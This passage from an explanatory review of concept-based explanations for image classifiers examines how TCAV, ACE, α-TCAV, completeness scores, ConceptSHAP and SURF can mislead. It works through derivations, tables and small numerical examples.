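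The preference for sub-concepts is less impressive than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because a crop usually resembles a small group chosen for its similarity to that crop more than it resembles the larger group around it. If CRAFT had divided a concept by background colour, people would probably still have preferred the smaller group. Splitting a concept tends to make the examples within each part more alike, but the parts may differ little from each other, as with the ocean concepts.

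### Rating consistency directly

Researchers can also ask people how consistent a concept is. In the 2026 study of CFM, Wittenmayer and colleagues set up this task like their naming task, with the same numbers of concepts and random controls, but asked workers to rate each concept's consistency from 1 ("not consistent") to 5 ("completely consistent"). After they removed unreliable workers, 152 remained.

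Workers rated more than half of the concepts as mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of workers gave at least a 3. Wittenmayer and colleagues dropped anyone who gave a random control a score above 3, reasoning that such a worker had probably misunderstood the task or answered at random. The remaining control scores are therefore all 3 or lower, so comparing the real concepts with them would be circular. If anything, the rule probably makes the scores for the real concepts too low, since it removes generous raters.

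Rarely active concepts scored slightly higher on consistency than frequently active ones, as in the naming task, and Wittenmayer and colleagues give the same explanation for both results. They had sorted the concepts into five equal-sized groups by the share of images that activated them and sampled evenly from each group. Because frequently active concepts appear in more explanations, the average over concepts slightly overstates how consistent the concepts in a typical explanation are.

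These ratings measure only likeness, and some concepts in CFM overlap on purpose. CFM arranges its concepts in a hierarchy, in which "ship boat" is the parent of "sailboat". One concept counts as another's parent if at least 75% of the child's total activation falls on image patches where the parent is also active. In a separate task, workers rated most of 990 such pairs as mostly or fully related. Because a sailboat is also a boat, no parent can differ from its child in the way coherency requires. In a hierarchy, it makes more sense to require siblings, such as "sailboat" and "ferry", to differ from each other.

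People may also differ in what they call "mostly consistent". *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses a clicking task instead of ratings or intruders. Participants study a feature's examples, then click where they expect the feature to be in a new image. Someone who has understood what the examples share should be able to find the feature, though one that fills most of the image is easy to click by luck.

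### When the network's similarities are not ours

The intruder test also measures how well people's judgments of similarity agree with similarity in the network's activations, which ACE uses to form its clusters. An intruder from another cluster will usually have activations unlike those of the other examples. If people cannot find it, they are probably judging similarity differently.

The two notions can differ considerably. *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025) used sets of six images in which one did not fit a geometric or topological concept. The researchers took the network's choice to be the image whose activations were, on average, least similar to those of the others. ResNet-50 chose correctly 37.78% of the time, well above the 16.67% expected by chance, but in the other 62% of cases it chose an image that did fit the concept.

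Ghorbani and colleagues list this mismatch as one possible cause of ACE's incoherent concepts, along with errors in segmentation and clustering. They defend ACE by saying that no incoherent concept ranked among a class's five most important. If that holds, the problem hardly matters for a reader who looks only at the top five.

There is little evidence for this defence. Ghorbani and colleagues do not say who judged the 500 concepts in the top fives, or by what standard. Their intruder test covered only 15 of ACE's concepts. Participants found all 15 coherent, but even if 18% of ACE's concepts were incoherent, a random sample of 15 would include no incoherent ones about 5% of the time ($0.82^{15}\approx0.05$).

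Incoherent concepts may also rank low partly because of how they are scored. If a cluster mixes unrelated things, they have no common feature that a linear classifier could detect, so the concept vector may point in a fairly arbitrary direction. Ghorbani and colleagues report that inconsistent concepts had either low TCAV scores or scores that did not differ significantly from chance. Such a cluster could still contain a few segments of something the network relies on.

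A cluster that is tight for the network but looks like a jumble to people is more worrying, because its concept vector would be reliable and its importance score could be high. If Ghorbani and colleagues' claim about the top-five concepts is right, none of those concepts is such a cluster, but the claim covers only one layer of one network, Inception-V3.

People can also see a coherent group where a network does not. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested networks on microscopy images and on Rangoli, a South Asian decorative art made of geometric and floral patterns. People can easily recognise either group, but neither is a class in ImageNet. The networks' activations varied much more within these groups than within familiar ImageNet classes. ACE might scatter patches of Rangoli over several clusters, and an intruder test would not reveal this, because people see only the clusters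 that ACE has formed. This is a failure if the explanation is meant to describe what is in the pictures, but an explanation of the network should not present Rangoli as one concept if the network does not represent it as one.

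## Importance of a single concept

People can recognise patches of asphalt and group them together, but a network may not need asphalt to recognise a police van. Ghorbani and colleagues call a concept important for a class if it must be present for the network to predict that class correctly. In their example, the object is necessary but the background colour is not. But ACE ranks concepts by their TCAV scores, which are based on the effects of small changes in the activations and do not directly measure necessity. Unnecessary concepts can therefore rank above necessary ones.

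### Necessity, sufficiency and sensitivity

A concept is necessary for a prediction if removing it from the picture changes the prediction. It is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything else is removed. Suppose a network can recognise a police van by either its lettering or its roof lights. In a picture that shows both, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, because the network can still use the other. If the network recognises the van only when both are present, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

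*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines degrees of sufficiency by keeping one part of the input fixed and replacing the rest with random values from a reference distribution. The part is sufficient to within $\epsilon$ if the average prediction stays within $\epsilon$ of the original. Whether a part is sufficient therefore depends on the reference distribution. For example, the lettering on a van might be enough to identify it when the rest of the image is replaced with plain grey, but not when it is replaced with pieces of shop signs.

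*Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), a paper about time series, expresses both properties as probabilities. Let $\hat{y}$ be the original prediction, $\hat{y}_{\text{keep}}$ the prediction from the chosen part alone, and $\hat{y}_{\text{remove}}$ the prediction without that part. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are then

$$PN=P(\hat{y}_{\text{remove}}\neq\hat{y}\mid\hat{y}_{\text{keep}}=\hat{y}),\qquad PS=P(\hat{y}_{\text{keep}}=\hat{y}\mid\hat{y}_{\text{remove}}\neq\hat{y}).$$

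Suppose a researcher tests the lettering in 100 pictures of police vans and gets these counts:

| | Removing the lettering changes the prediction | Removing it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Lettering alone gives the same prediction | 30 | 40 |
| Lettering alone gives another prediction | 10 | 20 |

The probability of necessity is 30 out of 70, or 43%, and the probability of sufficiency is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The lettering is both necessary and sufficient in 30% of the pictures.

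Sensitivity measures the effect of slightly changing a concept, not of removing it. Suppose the score for "zebra" rises with the number of stripes up to ten and then stays flat. In a picture with thirty stripes, one more makes no difference, so the sensitivity to stripes is zero, but the network might predict "horse" if there were none. Conversely, a little more asphalt might slightly raise the score for "police van" even if the network recognises every van without it. ACE's score of only 0.46 for parts of the European gallinule therefore does not mean that the network could recognise the bird without them.

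### How TCAV turns examples into a score

To measure sensitivity, Kim and colleagues split the network at a layer $l$. The first part turns a picture $x$ into activations $f_l(x)$, and the second part, $h_{l,k}$, turns these into the score for class $k$. For the concept "striped", a linear classifier learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $w\cdot a+b$ is positive for the activations $a$ of most striped pictures and negative for those of most random pictures. The classifier's boundary is the flat surface where $w\cdot a+b=0$. Any two points $a$ and $a'$ on it satisfy $w\cdot(a-a')=0$, so $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary. Dividing $w$ by its length gives the concept activation vector $v$.

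The sensitivity of a picture to the concept is the rate at which its class score changes as its activations move along $v$. This is a directional derivative, and it equals the dot product of $v$ with the gradient of the class score:

$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v)-h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v.$$

For example, suppose a layer has two activations and the classifier has weights $(3,4)$. The weights have length 5, so $v=(0.6,0.8)$. If the gradient for one zebra picture is $(1,-0.5)$, its sensitivity is $0.6-0.4=0.2$, and moving its activations by 0.1 along $v$ raises the zebra score by about 0.02. If the gradient for another picture is $(0.5,-1)$, its sensitivity is $0.3-0.8=-0.5$, and the same move lowers the score.

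The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures $X_k$ with a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k: S(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose 90 zebra pictures have a sensitivity of $+0.01$ and 10 have a sensitivity of $-1$. The score is 0.9, which suggests that stripes support the prediction, but the mean sensitivity is $(0.9-10)/100=-0.091$. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that accounts for the size of the sensitivities.

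The choice of layer also affects the score. If no non-linear step follows the layer, the gradient is the same for every picture, so all the signs agree and the score from a single vector is exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues skip such layers for this reason in *Explaining Explainability* (2024).

Kim and colleagues test whether a score differs from 0.5 with a two-sided t-test over their roughly 500 training runs, each with different random pictures. They halve the significance threshold to reduce false positives. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Researchers now often use fewer runs. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses 30 vectors per concept and a threshold of 0.05. Nicolson and colleagues also use 30, but with a threshold of 0.01, and they compare the scores with those of vectors trained only on random pictures. These random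 scores usually average close to 0.5.

A statistically significant score can still be close to 0.5. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is 4.5 standard errors above 0.5 and therefore significant. Over 30 runs, the same average is only 1.1 standard errors above 0.5.

### Adding, removing and stitching concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's ranking on 1,000 validation photographs from the 100 classes they had studied. They divided each photograph into segments of several sizes and assigned each segment to the ACE concept with the most similar examples. They added or removed concepts one at a time, starting with the highest TCAV score, and repeated this in random and reverse order for comparison. The network regained about 80% of its original accuracy with only the top five concepts, and it misclassified more than 80% of the photographs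 it had previously got right when those five were removed.

Adding concepts tests whether they are sufficient, and removing them tests whether they are necessary, but both figures are for five concepts together. If a network recognises vans by either lettering or roof lights, removing both will break the prediction even though neither is necessary on its own. The removal test therefore does not show that any single concept meets ACE's own definition of importance. (How much of a network's accuracy a whole set of concepts can recover is a separate criterion, completeness.)

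Testing one concept at a time would be difficult because the segments overlap. A large segment showing a van's door may contain a small segment showing lettering, so removing "door" also removes the lettering. Concepts also cover different amounts of the picture, and removing a large area may confuse the network whatever the area shows. Removing random patches of the same total size for comparison would separate the effect of the concepts from that of the missing area.

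Ghorbani and colleagues also placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture, making 100 such pictures per class. The network classified more than 80% of the pictures correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. The paper gives chance accuracy as 0.001%, but a random choice among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time, so an accuracy of 40% is 400 times the chance level.

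These results are good evidence that the four concepts together are sufficient for the network to recognise some classes, even when the parts are not arranged as they are in the object. The network can recognise "zebra" from pieces of zebra skin and "basketball" from patches that include players' jerseys. However, the patches came from training photographs, so the network may have recognised them more easily than it would new ones. The test also does not show whether the concepts are necessary, since a network that recognises basketball from jerseys may recognise it just as well from a ball and a hoop.

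### Testing TCAV on pictures with captions

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on their four networks trained with captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. At a caption noise level of 0.3, for example, random words such as "rabbit" replaced 30% of the correct captions. The approximate ground truth was again each network's accuracy without captions. For the TCAV scores, the researchers trained one vector on pictures of the class and another on captions, shuffling the remaining pixels so that the caption vector could not reflect the picture.

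For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the picture was high at every noise level. For cucumbers, the networks differed, and both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the captions became noisier. This comparison is a useful check because it links sensitivities inside the network to its accuracy when part of its input is missing.

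But the ground truth only shows whether the picture is sufficient without the caption. A network that can use either will do well without captions and may still rely on them when they are present. Testing it on pictures with misleading captions would help show whether it does. If a network classifies a cab as a cucumber because of the caption, it relies on captions even if it can recognise cabs without them.

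The 50 people who judged saliency maps for two of these networks saw no TCAV scores. Each completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two saliency methods. They were right 52% of the time, or on about 156 of 300 tasks, six more than guessing would give. Whenever one saliency method conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

People might misread TCAV scores too. They could easily take a score of 0.9 to mean that stripes account for 90% of the prediction, when it only means that the zebra score would rise for 90% of the pictures. To compare the two kinds of explanation, a researcher would have to show maps to some people and TCAV scores to others, and ask both groups the same questions about the same networks.

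Kim and colleagues also found some evidence outside this artificial task when they applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 had a relatively high TCAV score for grade 1, and the network often gave grade 2 to eyes that should have had grade 1. The doctor they consulted wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. The high score is consistent with the grading errors, but it does not prove that the aneurysms caused them.

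### High scores for concepts the network does not need

A concept vector shows that a layer encodes a concept, but later layers may not use that concept. (Self-explaining networks avoid this problem because they compute the prediction from the concept values.) *Best of both worlds* (2021) describes a small network that classifies red and green bars as vertical or horizontal. The network reached 100% accuracy on the test data, but colour, which was unrelated to orientation, still had a significant TCAV score in two of the three layers.

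The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but TCAV counts only their signs. A colour vector will almost never be exactly perpendicular to the gradient, and even a tiny deviation can give most pictures the same sign. The deviation may be similar across training runs, so the significance test does not necessarily filter it out.

*Cause and Effect* (2021) gives a more surprising example from a network trained on captioned pictures. No dog in the training data had the caption "cat", so the network had no reason to learn that the word "cat" supports "dog". Yet the sensitivity of the "dog" score to that caption was positive for every picture tested. Either the vector did not represent the caption properly, or the effect of a small move along it poorly predicted the effect of adding the whole word.

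Concepts that occur together can also make importance scores misleading. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes. When colours, shapes and textures combined freely, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". When only triangles could be red, "red" had a high score too. The network classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles correctly, so the researchers think it unlikely that the network used the colour. They attribute the score to the similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle".

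The perfect accuracy shows that red is not necessary, because the network also recognised triangles of other colours, but it does not show that the network ignores red. Every red shape in the altered pictures was a triangle, so a network could use red as extra evidence for "triangle" without making any mistakes. The high score may therefore measure sensitivity correctly and still mislead a reader who takes it to mean that striped triangles have to be red. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the wider problem that a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts.

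Scores can also change from layer to layer. In another network trained on artificial shapes, Nicolson and colleagues found that "cross" supported a class in one layer and counted against it in the next, although the classifiers identified shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. To measure how common this is, they calculated an agreement score that is 1 if a concept has the same direction of influence in every layer, 0.5 if the layers split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. For the artificial shapes, the score averaged 0.84 and was 0.5 or lower in 23% of cases. For a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, it averaged 0.87 and was 0.5 or lower in 14% of cases.

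Two layers can give different results for the same concept without either result being wrong, because their vectors may represent different aspects of the concept. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a vector in one layer has an exact equivalent in a later one only if the computation between them has a special form, which they consider unlikely in practice. They recommend testing several layers. ACE uses only one, so we cannot tell from its scores whether a concept would rank as highly in other layers.

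### When the vector points in the wrong direction

The linear classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates the concept pictures from the others, which may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) attributes the difference to distractors, such as noise and unrelated features, which the classifier takes into account to separate the groups better.

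A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a concept raises the first of two activations by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so its true direction is $(1,0)$. Both activations also contain normally distributed noise with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The weights of the best linear classifier are then proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

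The classifier subtracts part of the second activation because this cancels some of the noise in the first. This helps it detect the concept but turns its vector 39 degrees away from the true direction. If the class score depends only on the second activation, with a gradient of $(0,1)$, the true sensitivity to the concept is zero. But the classifier's vector gives a sensitivity of $-0.62$ for every picture and a TCAV score of 0, which would suggest that the concept consistently counts against the class. Retraining the classifier on new random pictures would give almost the same vector, so the wrong result would pass the significance test.

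Pahde and colleagues propose using the difference between the average activations of pictures with and without the concept as the concept's direction. In the example, this gives the correct direction, $(1,0)$. They tested the method by adding artificial concepts, such as timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, and comparing the activations of the same picture with and without the concept. In every convolutional layer of the VGG16 network, on all three datasets they tried, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector was. The classifier's vector was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it, so it may still be the better choice for detecting a concept.

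They also tested TCAV scores on artificial birds from ten classes. Each class had one defining part, such as a wing or a beak, while the other parts varied at random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. They measured how far each TCAV score was from 0.5, which gives a maximum distance of 0.5. In two of the three networks, the average distance reached this maximum when the concept vectors were differences of averages, but fell short when they came from classifiers. In the third network, all the methods reached it. This measure ignores the direction of the effect, so a score of 0 counts as a full success even though it would mean that the defining part counts against its class.

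Averaging does not separate concepts that occur together. If only triangles can be red, the average of the red pictures also reflects their shape. Averages from a limited number of pictures are also never exact. In the example with two activations, the estimate might be $(1,0.01)$ one time and $(1,-0.01)$ the next. Both are excellent estimates of the direction, but the TCAV score is 1 with the first and 0 with the second.

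### Why more data may not settle the score

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much the choice of random examples affects the result. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. The sensitivity of each input becomes more stable at the same rate. They confirmed this in experiments with 10 to 300 random examples per vector, on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text. In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant. They attributed this to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, where a small change in the vector can flip the sign of the sensitivity.

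*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) models this for a single picture. If the picture's true sensitivity is $\mu$, the estimate from $N$ examples is normally distributed around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The chance that the estimate is positive is $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table compares a neutral concept with a weak one.

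| Examples $N$ | Chance of a positive sign, $\mu=0$ | Chance of a positive sign, $\mu=0.05\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 69% |
| 400 | 50% | 84% |
| 2,500 | 50% | 99% |

With enough examples, the sign for the weak concept becomes reliable, but halving the sensitivity quadruples the number needed. For a neutral concept, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative no matter how many examples there are.

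Averaging over the pictures in a class does not remove the problem, because every picture's sensitivity is computed with the same concept vector. Suppose 60 pictures have a clearly positive sensitivity and 40 have a true sensitivity of zero. If those 40 have the same gradient, their estimated sensitivities all have the same sign, so the TCAV score is 1 about half the time and 0.6 otherwise.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the TCAV scores, because the variance of the average over $s$ runs is proportional to $1/s$. Schnoor and colleagues object that each run then has fewer examples and a noisier vector, which moves the average closer to 0.5. For the weak concept in the table, one run with all 2,500 examples has an expected score of 0.99, but 25 runs with 100 examples each have an expected average of 0.69. A stable average can therefore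 understate how consistently a concept supports a class.

### Replacing the sign count with a smooth curve

In α-TCAV, Schnoor and colleagues replace the count with the average of a smooth function, so a picture with sensitivity $S$ contributes $\Phi(\alpha S)$ instead of 0 or 1. A sensitivity far above zero contributes nearly 1, one far below zero contributes nearly 0, and one close to zero contributes about 0.5. $\alpha$ controls how steep the curve is. A very large $\alpha$ gives the original TCAV score, and a very small one gives a score near 0.5 whatever the sensitivities are.

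They derive two choices for $\alpha$. With $\alpha^\dagger=\sqrt{N}/\sigma$, each picture contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior preference for any value. With $\alpha^*=\sqrt{N/(s-1)}/\sigma$, the expected score is the same as when averaging $s$ separate runs, but only a single vector is used, trained on all the examples. The uncertainty differs between pictures, so in practice they divide each sensitivity by its own standard error to get $t$. A picture then contributes $\Phi(t)$ under the first choice and $\Phi(t/\sqrt{s-1})$ under the second.

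For one picture and a neutral concept, with five runs as the comparison, their model gives these variances:

| Method | Variance of the score |
|---|---|
| Original count, one vector | 0.250 |
| Average of five runs | 0.050 |
| α-TCAV with $\alpha^*$ | 0.032 |
| α-TCAV with $\alpha^\dagger$ | 0.083 |

Both versions of α-TCAV are more stable than the original count, but their variance doesn't shrink as $N$ grows, because the curve steepens at the same rate as the estimate becomes more precise. With a fixed $\alpha$, the score would converge to $\Phi(\alpha\mu)$, but this value would depend on the arbitrary choice of $\alpha$ and on the scale of the class score.

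The repair also does not make the score a measure of how strong an effect is, because α-TCAV discounts small sensitivities only when they are uncertain. Suppose that every standard error is 0.05 in the earlier example, where 90 zebra pictures have a sensitivity of $+0.01$ and 10 have $-1$. Each of the 90 pictures now contributes $\Phi(0.2)\approx0.58$ and the other 10 contribute almost nothing, so the score with $\alpha^\dagger$ falls from 0.9 to 0.52, which seems more reasonable. But if more data reduces the standard errors to 0.001, the 90 pictures contribute almost 1 each and the score returns to 0.9, although the mean sensitivity is still negative.

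Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on ten attributes and ten classes from a dataset of bird photographs, training each vector 250 times on new samples. The version with $\alpha^*$ had the lowest variance and stayed close to the average of five runs. The variance of every method fell as the number of examples grew, presumably because few of the concepts were exactly neutral. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so smoothing mainly affects how much a reader should trust a score and seldom changes which concept comes first.

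The researchers judged accuracy by comparing the signs with those from a reference vector trained on many more pictures, and the results depended considerably on the choice of reference. One reference compared all the birds that had an attribute with all those that lacked it. This vector could partly represent the species, since some attributes are more common in certain species. The other reference compared birds within each species and averaged the results. The share of pictures with a positive sensitivity sometimes differed widely between the two. The version with $\alpha^\dagger$ did particularly well against the first reference, while $\alpha^*$ was more robust against the second. As more data made the vectors more stable, some of the smoothed scores moved slightly further from the second reference, because the vectors were settling on a direction that still mixed the attribute with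 the species.

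## Whether a set of concepts accounts for the model's predictions

Ten concepts can each have a TCAV score of 1 and together still leave most of a prediction unexplained. Suppose a network adds up 100 activations to get its score for "police van", and each of ten concept vectors points along a different one of those activations. A small move along any of the ten vectors raises the class score for every picture, so all ten concepts have a TCAV score of 1. But if all 100 activations vary independently and by the same amount, the ten concepts account for only a tenth of the class score's variance. Concepts can also repeat each other, so a reader may learn little more from ten clusters of lettering than from one.

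*On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposes scoring a set of concepts as a whole. It calls a set complete if the concept scores alone are enough to recover the model's predictions.

### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues split the network at one layer, as TCAV does. For each region of the picture, they take the dot product of its activations with each concept vector, set values below a threshold to zero and rescale the rest. These numbers are the concept scores. A small neural network $g$, with 500 hidden units, then tries to rebuild the layer's activations from the concept scores, and the rest of the original network makes a prediction from the rebuilt activations. They train $g$ to make these predictions as accurate as possible. If $A_c$ is the best accuracy that any $g$ achieves, $A_f$ the accuracy of the original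 model and $a_r$ the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness of the set is

$$\eta=\frac{A_c-a_r}{A_f-a_r}.$$

For example, if a model with ten equally common classes is 90% accurate and the best predictions from the concept scores alone are 70% accurate, completeness is $(70-10)/(90-10)=0.75$. A set of concepts can score highly even if people can't understand them. If every activation counts as its own concept, the set will usually be complete, but the explanation is no easier to read than the network.

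Both accuracies are measured against the true labels, as Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. Suppose the model misclassifies ten pictures out of 100, and the predictions from the concept scores are wrong for ten others. Both accuracies are 90%, so completeness is 1, although the two sets of predictions differ for 20 pictures. Kůr and colleagues instead measure how closely the best possible mapping from the concept scores reproduces the model's outputs, including its errors.

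### Dividing the credit among concepts

To measure how much each concept contributes, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Their version, ConceptSHAP, adds the concepts one at a time in every possible order and gives each concept its average gain in completeness. For a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, the value of concept $i$ is

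$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{i\}}\frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{i\})-\eta(S)\big].$$

The values add up to the completeness of the whole set. Interchangeable concepts get equal values, and a concept that never adds to completeness gets zero.

The advantage over scoring concepts separately is clearest for "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose a network answers "yes" if a picture contains stripes or dots but not both, and each pattern appears independently in half of the pictures. Someone who knows only about the stripes can do no better than guess, because the answer still depends on the dots. The completeness of either concept alone is therefore 0, while the two together have a completeness of 1. Stripes add nothing if they come first and 1 if they come second, so

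$$s_{\text{stripes}}=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0.5,$$

and dots get 0.5 as well.

TCAV could miss both concepts. If $a$ and $b$ measure stripes and dots from 0 to 1, a smooth version of XOR is $a+b-2ab$, and its slope with respect to $a$ is $1-2b$. More stripes therefore raise the model's output when there are no dots and lower it when there are dots. Half of the pictures with the answer "yes" have only stripes and half have only dots, so the TCAV score for stripes is 0.5, the same as for an irrelevant concept.

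One of the reviewers for NeurIPS (2020) called the XOR example more pathological than typical, since part of a set usually gives partial information. ConceptSHAP also has trouble with a more ordinary case. If lettering and roof lights always appear together on police vans and either one is enough to recognise the van, each has a completeness of 1 on its own:

| Case | First concept alone | Second concept alone | Both | ConceptSHAP of each |
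|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The completeness values are the same in both cases, even though a reader who ignores one concept loses everything in the first case and nothing in the second. An explanation would have to report the completeness of the smaller sets too to distinguish such cases.

A concept's ConceptSHAP value can also differ from its effect on the output. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, with a joint completeness of 0.97. One concept consisted of blunt condemnation, with words such as "worst" and "awful", and another of milder complaints. Adding five fragments of the blunt kind to each review lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while fragments of the milder kind lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP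 value, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with weakly negative reviews that the blunt concept misses. (The four values add up to only 0.90, perhaps because they estimated them by regression.)

### Five shapes that matter

Yeh and colleagues also developed a way to find concepts by maximising completeness directly. To make the concepts understandable to people, the method favours concept vectors that lie close to their most similar patches and differ from each other. To test it, they made pictures in which 15 shapes each appeared with a probability of one half, in random colours and positions. The network had to predict 15 yes-or-no labels that depended only on the first five shapes. One label was whether the third shape was present, and five of the others involved XOR.

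They compared their method with k-means, PCA and two versions of ACE, one using square patches and the other segments. Each method supplied five concepts. The participants were 20 graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning, who each judged two randomly chosen methods, so every method had eight judges. For each concept, they looked at the ten patches nearest to its vector and chose the shape that was most common and coherent. Yeh and colleagues counted how many of the five relevant shapes a participant found, and how many of a participant's five answers matched the group's most frequent answer:

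| Method | Relevant shapes found | Answers agreeing with the group |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, patches | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| ACE, segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 |

For the patch version of ACE, 37 of the 40 answers agreed with the group, but every participant found exactly three of the five relevant shapes. More participants would not have found the other two, because they were missing from the concepts shown. Two of ACE's concepts showed the same shape. One k-means concept showed a shape unrelated to the labels, and one PCA concept showed two shapes in all ten patches.

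People can easily understand a set of concepts, and agree on what each one means, even when the set omits things the model uses. Naming and intruder tests cannot detect such omissions.

The study is less useful for ranking the methods. Yeh and colleagues knew that five shapes mattered and asked for five concepts, so a single duplicate meant missing a shape. They also chose ACE's five concepts from 15 clusters by TCAV score, which can miss the shapes in an XOR. With more concepts, ACE might have found all five shapes. The NeurIPS reviewer who called the XOR example pathological also wanted a user study with real photographs, where nobody knows in advance which concepts are right.

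### When the mapping does the explaining

The completeness score counts any information that $g$ can extract from the concept scores, even if a reader could not extract it. Suppose a layer has two activations that always take the form $(t,2t)$. A meaningless concept vector, $(3,-1)$, then gives the concept score $3t-2t=t$. Because $g$ can rebuild both activations exactly from this score, the meaningless concept is complete, leaving aside the threshold.

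Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove a general version of this. If a layer's activations vary in only $m$ directions, $m$ random concept vectors are enough to recover them, even if the layer has thousands of units. Turning the scores into yes-or-no answers may not solve the problem. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits.

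Kumar and Ahuja make this their main objection in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They argue that the surrogate, the function connecting an explanation to the model's output, should resemble what readers do in their heads. A reader who sees that a picture has a lot of lettering, and that lettering is important, can add up such contributions but can't mentally run a neural network with a million parameters.

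Their alternative, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), involves no training. It predicts the score of every class by multiplying each concept's score by its stated importance and adding up the results. It then measures the average difference between these class scores and the model's. For a second error measure, SURF converts both sets of scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives the share of probability that the explanation assigns to the wrong classes.

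To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise about 100 kinds of object. Its last layer has a weight vector for each class, so a perfect explanation of that layer has one concept per class, pointing along the weight vector, with the vector's length as its importance. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the concept vectors too. A good measure should give the explanation a worse score at each step.

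| Explanation | Same top class as the model, learned mapping | Same top class, SURF | Misplaced probability, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.86 |
| Random importances and concepts | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.88 |

With the learned mapping from Yeh and colleagues' measure, random concepts scored far better than a perfect explanation.

The two surprising results in the learned-mapping column have different causes. The 9% for the perfect explanation must be a failure of training, because a suitable mapping almost certainly exists. If $w_i$ is the weight vector of class $i$ and $p_i$ its concept score, the mapping has to turn $p_i$ into activations whose dot product with $w_i$ is $p_i\lVert w_i\rVert$. It can return $p_i u$, where $u$ satisfies $w_i\cdot u=\lVert w_i\rVert$ for every class. These conditions form about 100 linear equations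 in 2,048 unknowns, which have a solution unless some weight vectors are linear combinations of others. Yeh and colleagues define completeness by the best possible mapping, so better training could fix the 9%, but it would not fix the 97.6% for random concepts because a better search can only raise that figure.

Learned mappings do not always reduce error much. Kůr and colleagues extracted concepts from a ResNet-50 with five methods, each with its own way of turning concepts back into activations. New mappings fitted to the same concepts reduced the error in the model's outputs by at most about 9%. But these methods learn concepts to rebuild the activations, so a new mapping probably had little left to recover.

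Another way to avoid the problem is to calculate completeness from the model's weights. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, apply this to a network whose last step is linear. They split a class's weight vector $w$ into a part that the concepts span and a remainder $w^\perp$ perpendicular to all of them, and define completeness as

$$\eta=1-\frac{\lVert w^\perp\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

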